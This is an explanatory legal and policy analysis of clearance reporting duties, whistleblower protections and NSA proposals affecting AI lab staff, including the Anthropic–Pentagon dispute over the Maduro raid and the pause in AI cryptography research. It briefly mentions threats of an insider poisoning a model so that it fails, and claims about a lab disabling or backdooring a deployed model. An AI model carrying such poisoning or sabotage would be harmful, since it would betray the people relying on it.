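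Changing jobs can create new conflicts. *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Weil's startup wants to take over work that drugmakers now send to Chinese firms, especially WuXi AppTec. In June 2026 the Pentagon added WuXi to a list of companies it links to China's military, though a judge blocked the listing in August. Nothing suggests that Weil was involved in the listing, but his company could gain from such a listing, so the Army's rules would require him to stay out of any work on it.

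The published rules also don't cover what happens if the Army wants an officer's knowledge of their employer. Suppose a general asks Bosworth how Meta's next model will work. Federal ethics rules forbid him to use the Army's nonpublic information for Meta's benefit, but they don't give him permission to tell the Army Meta's secrets. The U.S. Code's chapter on trade secrets exempts lawful government activity, so the Army probably wouldn't break it by asking. He would still have his contract with Meta, and whether a military order could override it is untested. The sensible course would be to ask Meta first.

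The Army hasn't published the members' clearances, so it isn't clear which of them also owe it reports under SEAD 3.

### Protection for people who report wrongdoing

A cleared employee who reports wrongdoing could lose both their job and their clearance. Different laws apply to each loss because the lab controls the job and the government controls the clearance.

The main law protecting an employee's job is 10 U.S.C. 4701. It bars Pentagon contractors from firing, demoting or otherwise punishing employees for reporting gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a violation of law related to a defense contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee must reasonably believe the information is evidence of one of these problems. Protected reports include those made to members of Congress, inspectors general, officials who oversee the contract,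 and managers at the company whose job is to investigate misconduct.

The Pentagon's inspector general investigates complaints of retaliation, and the department can order the company to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages. If the department refuses or takes too long, the employee can sue. A similar law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, covers contractors to most civilian agencies. No agreement or condition of employment can waive the rights under that law (Federal Register, 2023). It is less certain how these laws apply to an "other transaction agreement" like OpenAI's.

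Employees on intelligence contracts have less protection. 10 U.S.C. 4701 excludes reports about an intelligence agency's activities or about anything learned while working for one. Since 2018 another law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, has forbidden retaliation against these employees for lawful reports to recipients such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. But it leaves enforcement to the president and gives employees no clear right to sue.

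Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), which President Obama signed in 2012, forbids officials from taking away someone's clearance in retaliation for a protected report. Congress enacted a similar rule in 2014 (50 U.S.C. 3341) and made clear in 2018 that it covers contractors' employees. An employee who alleges retaliation can appeal within the agency and then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the case. The agency can restore the clearance and pay up to $300,000 in compensation.

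This protection matters because courts rarely review the loss of a clearance. But the statute doesn't provide for judicial review, and it requires "utmost deference" to the agency's view of the security threat when the agency claims it would have acted anyway. An employee whose agency invents a plausible security concern could have a hard time winning.

These federal laws mostly concern government work. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers dangers at the lab. It protects employees of frontier developers whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people at the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also can't punish them for reporting violations of the law's transparency rules. Large developers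 must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a researcher who thinks a lawful military use of a model is reckless can't rely on that definition for the complaint. SB 53 may not protect an ordinary software engineer at the same lab, but California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. No comparable federal AI law was in force when SB 53 took effect, though Senator Chuck Grassley had proposed one in May 2025.

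### Reporting wrongdoing that is classified

Whistleblower laws protect lawful disclosures. A cleared employee can lawfully give classified evidence to an inspector general through a secure channel, but not to a journalist, an uncleared lawyer or California's attorney general. Trade secret immunity allows disclosure to any lawyer, but SF 312 doesn't allow an employee to give classified information to an uncleared one. If a document contains both trade secrets and classified information, the employee must therefore follow the stricter rule, SF 312.

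The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives employees, including those of contractors, a way to report "urgent concerns" about intelligence activities to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible, and the agency head normally has seven more to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't forward it accurately, the employee can contact the committees directly after telling the agency head and getting instructions on how to do so securely. The law by itself gives little protection against retaliation.

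The hardest case at an AI developer may be a use of the model that is legal but breaks the company's agreement with the government. Suppose a cleared OpenAI researcher learns that a military unit has used the model in a way the agreement forbids, and the details are classified. If the use is also illegal, she can report it to the Pentagon's inspector general, and the law protects her. If it only breaches the agreement, the inspector general may not see it as wrongdoing, and she can't give the details to the uncleared executives who could object.

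A cleared researcher who learns of a violation can tell a cleared executive who needs the information to administer the contract. Cleared researchers will be a much more useful safeguard if the contract gives them someone to tell. A lab could insist that the contract name a cleared executive with authority to raise violations, and that the department accept that this executive has a need to know.

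### Which duty prevails

The table assumes that the employee reveals no more than necessary. "Untested" means that there is no known court decision on the situation.

| Conflict | Which duty prevails | Authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's agreement forbids a report that SEAD 3 requires | Government | NISPOM rule; courts' refusal to enforce contracts against public policy | General principle settled; untested for SEAD 3 |
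| The employee reports fraud on a government contract to an inspector general | Government | FAR 52.203-19; 10 U.S.C. 4701 or 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Settled for ordinary contracts; untested for AI developers' other transaction agreements |
| A report of a suspected crime contains a trade secret | Government | 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Settled in principle; the employee may have to prove the purpose |
| A required report contains a trade secret but no suspected violation | Probably government, for the required facts only | NISPOM rule and the lab's implied consent | Untested |
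| An official asks for lab secrets that no rule requires the employee to give | Employer | Duty of loyalty; confidentiality agreement | Settled in principle |
| An uncleared executive demands classified information | Government | Executive Order 13526; SF 312 | Settled |
| The lab needs classified details to fix its model | Government, until the agency approves wider access or an unclassified account | Executive Order 13526 | Rule settled; untested at an AI developer |
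| A reservist's Army task affects the reservist's own shares | Government; the reservist must withdraw from the task | 18 U.S.C. 208; Joint Ethics Regulation | Settled |
| The Army orders a reservist to reveal an employer's secrets | Unclear | Military law against contract and trade secret law | Untested |
| SB 53 protects a report to California's attorney general, but the evidence is classified | Government secrecy, for the classified facts | Federal secrecy law; SF 312 | Untested under SB 53 |
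| The government breaks the lab's usage terms legally, and the details are classified | Government, as to uncleared executives | Executive Order 13526; SF 312 | Untested |

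## What the government can learn about a lab through its cleared staff

Cleared employees must sometimes tell the government things whether or not their employer agrees. The reporting rules require a lot of detail about cleared people's lives but very little about their employer's technology. An AI developer's worry that these employees will pass information out of the lab without management's full knowledge is therefore reasonable, but only partly justified.

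### Four classes of information

Employees or the company must report some information about what happens at a lab. Employees may report other information, often with legal protection, but don't have to. Officials might informally ask for information that no rule requires, such as the date of the next model, because it would help them plan. The rules don't call for the rest, and officials rarely have a legitimate use for it.

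The table gives the usual class for six kinds of information and the facts that would make a report mandatory.

| Information | Usual class | When someone must report it |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's foreign ties | Nothing in the rules calls for it | The colleague is cleared and hides the tie, or the tie is a close relationship with the cleared employee |
| A suspected theft of model weights | Employees may report it | The company must if the theft may be espionage; a cleared employee must if the suspect is also cleared |
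| A security weakness | Employees may report it in some cases | It endangers classified information |
| An unreleased capability | Officials might ask | A contract or testing agreement requires the company to disclose it |
| A plan to refuse a government contract | Officials might ask | Never, as long as it is only a plan |
| Internal dissent | Nothing in the rules calls for it | Someone threatens to leak secrets or sabotage a model |

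A security weakness is the hardest of these to classify. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a cleared defense contractor must immediately tell the Defense Department about a cyber incident on a classified system. The report describes the technique used, summarizes the defense information at risk and includes a sample of any malicious software the company has isolated. For unclassified systems, the duty to report depends on the contract.

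A flaw that nobody has exploited isn't normally an incident, so a cleared engineer who notices that too many people can copy the lab's commercial weights has no duty to tell the government. She may be able to report it under California's SB 53 if her job involves assessing such risks, the lab is a large developer, and the flaw breaches the lab's published security commitments.

Even after a breach, the government has only a limited right to inspect a contractor's equipment. The department can ask for access, but the contractor has to give only enough to determine whether someone took information created by or for the department, and what they took. That information wouldn't normally include a commercial model, although a version trained specially for the military might count.

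None of the reporting categories in SEAD 3 covers an unreleased capability. If a lab's newest model is unusually good at breaking into computers, a cleared engineer who describes it to a Pentagon acquaintance is probably just breaching her confidentiality agreement. SB 53 would protect a report to a federal authority only in an extreme case.

A company must report an employee's dissent when it turns into a threat. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it failed the military. If an employee threatened to do this, the company would have to report possible sabotage to the FBI, even if the employee had no clearance. The rule bans reports based on rumor only in its paragraph on adverse information, so a cautious company might also report an angry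 joke.

### A foreign recruiter and a silent management

Suppose an uncleared colleague who works on model training tells a cleared engineer over lunch that a recruiter for a foreign research institute has offered him $20,000 for a few calls about the lab's unpublished methods. She mentions this to her manager, who already knows. The lab is about to close an investment round, and management prefers to stay silent.

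On these facts, the engineer doesn't have to report her colleague, though she may call the FBI. The duty to report a colleague's conduct applies only to cleared colleagues, and hers isn't cleared. The recruiter didn't approach her, so she has no approach of her own to report. Under the NISPOM rule, cleared employees must also report signs of an insider threat to classified information, but her colleague has no access to any.

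The company probably has to report the approach. An offer of cash for trade secrets, from an institute that may belong to a foreign state, is at least possible espionage, and the rule makes no exception for investment rounds. The lab's lawyers could argue that nothing happened at a company location, because the recruiter called the colleague's own phone. But staying silent for that reason would be risky, because the theft would probably happen at a company location.

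The company's separate duty to report suspicious contacts probably doesn't apply, because the colleague isn't cleared and the recruiter hasn't asked for classified information.

Management's silence can give the engineer a duty to report, even though the recruiter's approach didn't. If her manager is cleared and knowingly helps withhold a report that the rule requires, the manager is refusing to follow security requirements. SEAD 3 then requires her to report the manager, though still not the colleague. If the FSO also agreed to stay silent, she should go directly to the government.

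| What the facts turn out to be | The engineer | The company | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign company openly offers the colleague an ordinary job | No duty | No duty | Nobody |
| The recruiter wants trade secrets and may work for a foreign state | May report | Must report | The nearest FBI field office, with a copy to DCSA |
| The recruiter also wants details of the classified project | Must report | Must report | The FSO, from the engineer; DCSA and the FBI, from the company |
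| A cleared manager knowingly withholds the company's report | Must report the manager | Must still report the approach | The FSO or the government directly, from the engineer; the FBI and DCSA, from the company |

How much the lab can find out afterwards depends on whom she tells. If she goes to the FSO, the lab knows what she said. If she calls the FBI herself, the reporting rule doesn't require anyone to tell the lab. Management might learn of the call when agents ask to interview the colleague, or not at all.

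The lab has few other ways to find out whether the engineer made the call. DISS shows the FSO an employee's clearance status, but not whom the employee has called. The Privacy Act gives companies no right to request records. A request under the Freedom of Information Act would probably fail too, because the FBI can withhold records that would identify a confidential source. Management could ask the engineer, but punishing her for the call could violate California's whistleblower law if she reasonably suspected a crime.

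### Anthropic's question to Palantir

In early 2026, a question that Anthropic reportedly asked a business partner reached the Pentagon and contributed to its break with Anthropic. On January 3, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The military had access to Claude through Palantir, a defense software company. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, although he doubted that it played a meaningful role.

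Albergotti's account of the question relies on a senior Defense Department official. During a regular check-in between Anthropic and Palantir soon after the raid, an Anthropic official discussed the operation with a senior Palantir executive. The executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved, worried that it might resist such uses of its technology, and told the Pentagon about the conversation.

Other versions differ. In Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), an administration official said Anthropic had asked *whether* the military used its software in the raid. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* reports that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, an Anthropic employee had asked a Palantir counterpart *how* the software was used. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens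 to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said an Anthropic executive had asked in a way that implied disapproval, because "people were shot" during the raid.

Anthropic told Axios that it hadn't talked to the department about Claude's use in specific operations, and had talked to industry partners about it only in routine conversations on "strictly technical matters". It told Albergotti that the account of its exchange with Palantir was false. Amodei also denied the claim when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised it on February 24, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

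These denials are consistent with Anthropic having asked an innocent question. According to Scientific American, Anthropic disputes that its outreach was meant to signal disapproval, and Ma says the company called the inquiry routine. AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that Anthropic had good reason to ask, because President Trump and the country's top general had publicly described the raid in some detail. Trump said the lights of Caracas had gone out thanks to "a certain expertise that we have".

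Palantir's account is available only secondhand. Fortune (2026), citing The Hill, also reported that the Palantir executive took the question as disapproval.

Michael described his reaction on a podcast in March. According to Ma, he realized that troops could be at risk if the software refused during the next such operation, and he told Hegseth of this concern. Michael's memo recommending action against Anthropic cited the episode, and in a later court declaration he attributed the comment to an unnamed Anthropic executive.

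The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's record didn't show whether the executive had doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's morality or legality, or something else. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. The government didn't dispute that Amodei had told the department Anthropic had no objection before the department acted against the company.

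That court set aside one of the two supply-chain designations against Anthropic in August 2026. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court listed the episode among the department's reasons and noted Anthropic's suggestion that it reflected a misunderstanding. On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

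The published accounts describe business contact in which a supplier spoke to its partner and the partner spoke to its customer. None of the accounts mentions an FSO, DCSA, the FBI or a security report, and it isn't public whether either person in the conversation had a clearance.

Palantir might have had a formal duty to report under one reading of the NISPOM rule, which requires a contractor to report anyone's efforts to elicit information from a cleared employee. Those efforts could include questions about a classified operation. But officials complained that Anthropic might withhold its software, not that it was seeking secrets. The rule doesn't require a contractor to report that a supplier seems uneasy about a customer's operation.

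The episode is therefore weak evidence that security reports expose a lab's affairs. But it shows that an ambiguous remark can reach the Pentagon and be used against a lab even when no one files a security report.

### Reasons to take the channel seriously

The first reason for concern is that the reporting rules are worded broadly. Cleared employees must report "any activity" that raises doubts about a cleared colleague, and companies must report even possible espionage. An employee who stays silent risks losing her clearance and perhaps her job, while one who reports something harmless risks much less. An unsure employee is therefore likely to report, and to include more than the rules require.

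The lab won't see all of these reports, since employees can report directly to the government and investigators can interview them privately. DCSA's planned online self-reporting could let even routine personal reports bypass the FSO.

Reports that are harmless on their own can also reveal a lot when officials combine them. Five travel reports from the same lab in a month that mention meetings with a French company suggest a deal, though one would reveal little. Similarly, the company must give the reason when an employee withdraws from classified work, so several withdrawals over the same military project would show the government dissent that no rule requires anyone to report.

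Officials can then choose which facts to use. Michael's four-page memo treated one reported comment as a sign of hostility, although Amodei had said there was no objection. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court also held that the department didn't need to show a bad motive, because the law depends on what a company does to its product. On that reading, an innocent detail about how a lab trains or restricts its models could help justify excluding it from military work.

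Informal questions may matter more than reports, particularly at OpenAI, which has promised that cleared staff will work alongside its military customers. These employees will talk regularly with officials, some of whom may influence whether they keep their access. An engineer may find it awkward to decline to answer a friendly question about the next model, even though she has every right to.

### Reasons to think it is narrow

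Most reports that cleared employees owe concern whether a person is fit to hold secrets, and they have no field for a model's architecture or test results. Most employees of AI developers have no clearance and don't owe these reports, and the cleared ones don't necessarily work on the lab's most valuable projects. Government research also suggests that people seldom report their colleagues.

The dispute with Anthropic provides some evidence that officials learn little from cleared staff. The company already had such staff, yet Michael's memo relied partly on the risk that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later backed away from the claim that the company had backdoor access to deployed models. A government with a good source of technical information inside the lab should have known not to make that claim, though officials may have known and made it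 anyway.

A lab's own reports reveal more about its business than its employees' reports do. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a cleared contractor to disclose changes in its ownership or key managers, and talks that could reasonably lead to foreign control. A lab negotiating with a foreign sovereign wealth fund may have to tell DCSA long before it tells most of its staff. But the lab writes these reports itself, so it knows what the government has learned from them.

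Labs also give the government far more information by agreement. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing its Mythos model to anyone outside the company, and later gave government partners access. The Department of War and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to deploy models at the National Laboratories. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes another process, still largely confidential, that could influence how companies develop advanced AI. An official who wants to know what a model can do will learn more by testing it than by reading employees' travel reports.

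Dissent also tends to become public without help from cleared employees. An unnamed source told Axios in February that some Anthropic engineers were uneasy about working with the Pentagon. The Information, a technology news site, published an internal memo in which Amodei criticized the Pentagon and OpenAI. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. The same month, Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, announced online that she was resigning over the military's use of AI.

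The narrow view is more convincing for formal reports, from which the government learns a lot about cleared people and only a little about the lab. Informal conversations are harder to judge because nobody records them. A lab also has more freedom to control them than any other part of the channel.

### What a lab can do

A lab can separate its cleared teams from work they don't need to know about. If the engineers on a classified contract have no access to unreleased models or contract negotiations, they can't reveal much about either. But a cleared safety researcher who doesn't know the lab's latest findings is less useful to the military and to the lab. Separation also doesn't change the company's duty to tell the FBI about possible espionage by anyone.

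Cleared jobs normally go to US citizens, but federal law generally forbids employers to reserve other jobs for citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A lab that hired only citizens for nearby unclassified work, to keep the team together, could be breaking federal law.

Training should explain what each duty requires and where it stops. A cleared employee should know that she must report a stranger's interest in her classified project, doesn't have to report an uncleared colleague's relatives in China, and can decline to answer an official's question about the next model. The lab can tell staff to refer such questions to a named person, but it should clearly exempt required reports and protected whistleblowing, or employees may think they need permission for those too.

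Executives and sales staff need some of this training too, even if they are uncleared. The conversation between Anthropic and Palantir apparently took place at a routine meeting. A lab that wants to ask a partner how the military used its model could ask in writing and give its reason, such as investigating a technical fault. Officials could still misread the question, but the lab would have a record of what it said.

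A lab can keep a log of its own reports to the government, with the date, the recipient, the rule that required each report and any confidential business information it contained. The log would help the lab notice when it reports more than the rules require, or when several reports together reveal a secret project. Few people should be able to read the log, since it would contain damaging information about employees and perhaps the names of people who spoke in confidence. Any classified report would need separate, approved storage. The lab shouldn't make employees add their direct calls to the FBI or an inspector general to the log.

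The lab can also pay for independent lawyers to advise cleared staff. The company's own lawyers represent the company, so the engineer in the recruiter example couldn't rely on them to tell her whether she had to report her manager. An independent lawyer could advise her, and would normally have to keep her question confidential from the lab. She could discuss classified facts only if the lawyer was authorized to hear them, so the lab should look for lawyers who already have clearances.

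A lab may not discourage a required report, punish someone for making one, or make it depend on a manager's approval. It can ask employees to send routine reports through the facility security officer (FSO), but it can't stop them from going directly to the government. A lab that knowingly withholds its own reports risks its facility clearance.

Individual managers can face criminal charges too. Federal law makes it a crime to use threats or corrupt persuasion to keep someone from telling federal law enforcement about a possible federal crime. The manager in the recruiter example could tell the engineer that the lab was preparing its own report to the FBI, but shouldn't pressure her to wait for it.

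## Proposals to require clearances for AI researchers outside government work

The duties described so far bind people who hold a clearance because of classified work or an earlier government career. On December 6, 2026, Reuters reported that the NSA, the government's main code-breaking agency, was considering extending clearances to people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography research.

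Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries the Reuters story, which relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. They also described ideas to give the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking finding made with AI, and to make it harder for commercial users to search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms with AI models. The agency has shared its proposed rules with AI companies.

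### The pauses in research

According to Reuters' sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic has held off since October, and Google nearly stopped its work in November.

The date of OpenAI's pause is less certain. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had recently told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*, dates that story to November 30. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, puts the pause in November. Oreskovic (2026), in *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research*, puts it in October,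 but this looks like a mistake, since he is summarizing the Reuters story, which gives that month for Anthropic.

Chen also told staff to keep any such work "need-to-know". The phrase comes from classification rules, but OpenAI was applying it to its own secrets, and no clearance was involved. The New York Times reported that the NSA had made a similar request. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency wanted the two companies to confine further research to a small team that coordinates closely with the NSA.

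Axios published its own account, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), on December 6. VandeHei writes that the three companies had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government AI testing office, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei found it unclear whether every lab had paused, and he doesn't mention clearances, so Reuters' two sources are still the only evidence for that proposal.

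The companies have confirmed part of the background. On December 2 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings. The statement doesn't mention a pause or clearances.

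OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the government was right to decide who sees a finding about encryption and when. On a podcast broadcast on December 6, he called encryption a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him as expecting "a new level of closeness" between the government and the companies. Requiring clearances is one way to control who sees a finding, but his published remarks don't endorse such a requirement.

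### What authority the NSA would have

Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be formal requirements, who would impose or police them, or how widely they would apply. It also couldn't learn how the NSA would enforce a clearance requirement.

The NSA has no general power to license private research. A weakness that OpenAI's model finds on OpenAI's computers doesn't become classified just because it is dangerous, since the government doesn't own or control the information and didn't commission it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep an invention secret, but only if someone has applied for a patent on it. The Commerce Department's export controls can stop a company from sharing controlled technology with foreigners, but they don't require American researchers to hold clearances.

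A contract would be simpler. If the NSA paid a lab to look for weaknesses, it could classify the results, and the ordinary rules for contractors would apply. A lab could refuse to sign, but three companies have reportedly stopped work because the NSA asked, so the agency may not need a formal rule to get them to comply.

A compulsory rule would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In *Marchetti* and *Snepp*, the courts enforced secrecy against people who had promised it in return for access, and a researcher who never had access has made no such promise. A case from the 1990s is also discouraging for the government. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a license to publish encryption source code, and a federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing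 took place.

### New duties for a researcher without a government contract

An uncleared cryptographer at an AI developer can fly to a conference in Beijing, marry a foreign citizen or publish a paper without telling the government. How much a clearance requirement would change this depends on the kind of clearance the NSA wanted.

| Duty | Eligibility only | Access to collateral secrets | SCI access |
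|---|---|---|---|
| Report foreign travel, foreign ties and other personal matters | Yes, if the lab is under the NISPOM rule | Yes | Yes |
| Report certain conduct by cleared colleagues | Yes, if the lab is under the NISPOM rule | Yes | Yes |
| Accept continuous vetting and a new questionnaire every five years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep classified information secret for life (SF 312) | No | Yes | Yes |
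| Submit texts related to SCI before publication (Form 4414) | No | No, though agency rules may require some review | Yes |

The NSA would probably prefer SCI access, which most of its own work requires. SCI access would put the researcher under much the same review duties as a former intelligence officer. Clearing a whole cryptography team would also require its members to report on each other, since the duty to report colleagues applies only between cleared people.

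A researcher who was only found eligible for a clearance would have to report her foreign travel and a French boyfriend, but she wouldn't have signed a promise of secrecy. Even SF 312, the nondisclosure agreement for classified information, wouldn't cover her discovery unless the government had found a way to classify it. A clearance requirement therefore can't keep a lab's findings secret unless the government also has the power to restrict the findings themselves.

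A researcher would also need a sponsor with a valid government requirement, which normally means a contract. A new regulation demanding clearances might count as such a requirement, and the NSA would be the obvious sponsor, but neither point has been settled publicly.

Each lab would start from a different position. OpenAI has an agreement for classified networks, but its March amendment excludes the NSA unless the two sign a new one. Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance, but the NSA is part of the department that declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government would therefore be trusting Anthropic's cryptographers with secrets while excluding its product. A startup with no classified work would first have to get a facility clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months.

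### Limited access authorizations for non-citizens

Non-citizens can't ordinarily hold a clearance. The exception is a limited access authorization, which lets a foreign national see specified classified information, up to Secret, for a particular government contract. Under the NISPOM rule, the person must have unusual skills that the contract urgently needs, and the company must be unable to readily find a suitable US citizen. Executive Order 12968 also requires that investigators be able to check the past ten years of the person's life, and it allows access only to information that the United States could release to the person's own country.

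These conditions are strict, but a famous cryptographer from Canada might meet them. A bigger obstacle is that a limited access authorization can't cover Top Secret information, nuclear weapons data, intelligence information or communications security information, which includes details of how the government protects its own messages. These categories include most of what the NSA would share with a cleared code-breaking team. The exception for foreign experts is therefore nearly useless for the work the agency is worried about, and permanent residents are no better off than people on temporary visas.

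Geo News reports that the companies would have to seek exemptions or restrict key research to American staff. If the NSA only asked for that restriction, complying could be illegal, because a request from an intelligence agency isn't a legal ground for reserving jobs for citizens. A lab with many foreign cryptographers may therefore prefer a formal rule to an informal understanding.

### Objections and replies

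Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies could continue the research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The joint statement makes a similar point, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Its signatories add that people come to trust cryptographic systems after repeated attempts to break them have failed.

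A supporter of the rules could answer that even if they didn't preserve a monopoly, a delay of a few months would help if websites and banks used it to replace the weak algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. If a Chinese lab could steal the method from an American one, protecting the American work would delay the Chinese lab, even though nobody can prevent independent discovery.

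This reply supports secrecy about particular findings better than it supports clearances. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both had clearances when they took classified documents. Vetting might catch a researcher with hidden ties to a foreign intelligence service, but much of the risk of theft comes from hackers, and background checks on employees do not stop them.

Some staff could also lose access to their own work. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might have their research classified and no longer be allowed to see it. This would be harsh and a poor way to keep a secret, because the researcher would still know the result, would never have signed SF 312, and would have a new reason to take a job abroad. An exemption for people who made a discovery would avoid the worst cases, but it would have to go well beyond the present limited access authorization.

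A source told Reuters that the pause had delayed Anthropic's work by nearly two months, while by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the 90 days refer to general ability and the labs have paused only one line of research. Still, researchers are reportedly frustrated that leading American firms have nearly stopped testing old algorithms just as those algorithms' weaknesses have become urgent.

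Clearances might look better by this measure, since cleared people could resume the work. If the NSA wants only a small team at each lab, it could clear a dozen citizens fairly quickly. A requirement for everyone whose model might find a cryptographic weakness would cover far more people, because much of number theory and the study of algorithms bears on cryptography, and an AI model can find a weakness when nobody is looking for one.

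Soghoian also objects that the NSA has two jobs, protecting American communications and reading foreign ones. Wheatley quotes him as saying that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". The agency has acted as both. In the 1970s it helped strengthen the Data Encryption Standard against an attack that academics hadn't yet discovered, but it also persuaded IBM to shorten the standard's key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key.

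The recent warning counts in the NSA's favor because, according to VandeHei, it came sooner than even the companies expected and included specific guidance. But a first look would let the NSA choose each time whether to warn the public or use the weakness, and the public would hear about the decision only when the NSA chose to warn.

### The voluntary review of 1981

The NSA has previously sought to review private cryptography research before publication. In 1977 one of its employees warned engineers that presenting such research at an international meeting could break export law. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, was trying to patent, then lifted the order after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, asked for talks with academics, and in 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities,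 set up the Public Cryptography Study Group.

In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary review on a trial basis. The NSA would tell researchers which areas of cryptography concerned it, and authors could send it their papers before publication. The agency would reply promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, giving reasons as far as it could. If an author disagreed, a five-member committee could examine the paper. The NSA's director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only give advice, so the author remained free to publish.

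Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought that even voluntary restraint would damage the field and that private citizens and businesses needed good public cryptography.

Some researchers voluntarily submitted papers to the NSA during the 1980s, and the agency objected to few of them. The practice faded as cryptography research grew and more of it moved outside the United States. Some were freer to refuse the agency's requests than others, as a 1989 case shows. Ralph Merkle had designed two ciphers at Xerox, which submitted his paper to the NSA. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and the company, a large government supplier, agreed. A copy then reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

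AI developers today are more like Xerox than like a tenured professor. They sell to the government and need its goodwill for export licenses, so they would find a request hard to refuse. The 1981 scheme at least had a published scope and an outside committee, neither of which appears in accounts of the NSA's present proposals. A first look could also include findings that a lab intended to keep to itself, while the old review covered papers that authors wanted to publish.

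### Earlier calls to clear or vet lab staff

Cryptography gave the NSA a particular reason to act, but others had already proposed clearing AI researchers because of what their models might become. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI developers were failing to protect secrets on which national security would soon depend. He wanted research staff to hold security clearances, undergo extreme vetting, work inside SCI facilities, be constantly monitored, and have less freedom to leave for another job, so that the secrets would be safe from the most capable foreign intelligence services. He doubted that a private company could provide this level of security, and expected the government to take charge of the most advanced AI development by 2027 or 2028.

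A month earlier, RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the government, proposed narrower measures in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security, the highest of which should stop most attacks by the most capable states. It recommends reducing the number of people with access to the weights and running insider threat programs. RAND also thought labs would need help from the national security community to reach the top level. Its plan concerned people who could copy the weights, while Aschenbrenner's would change the working life of everyone on the research staff.

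### Vetting by the labs themselves

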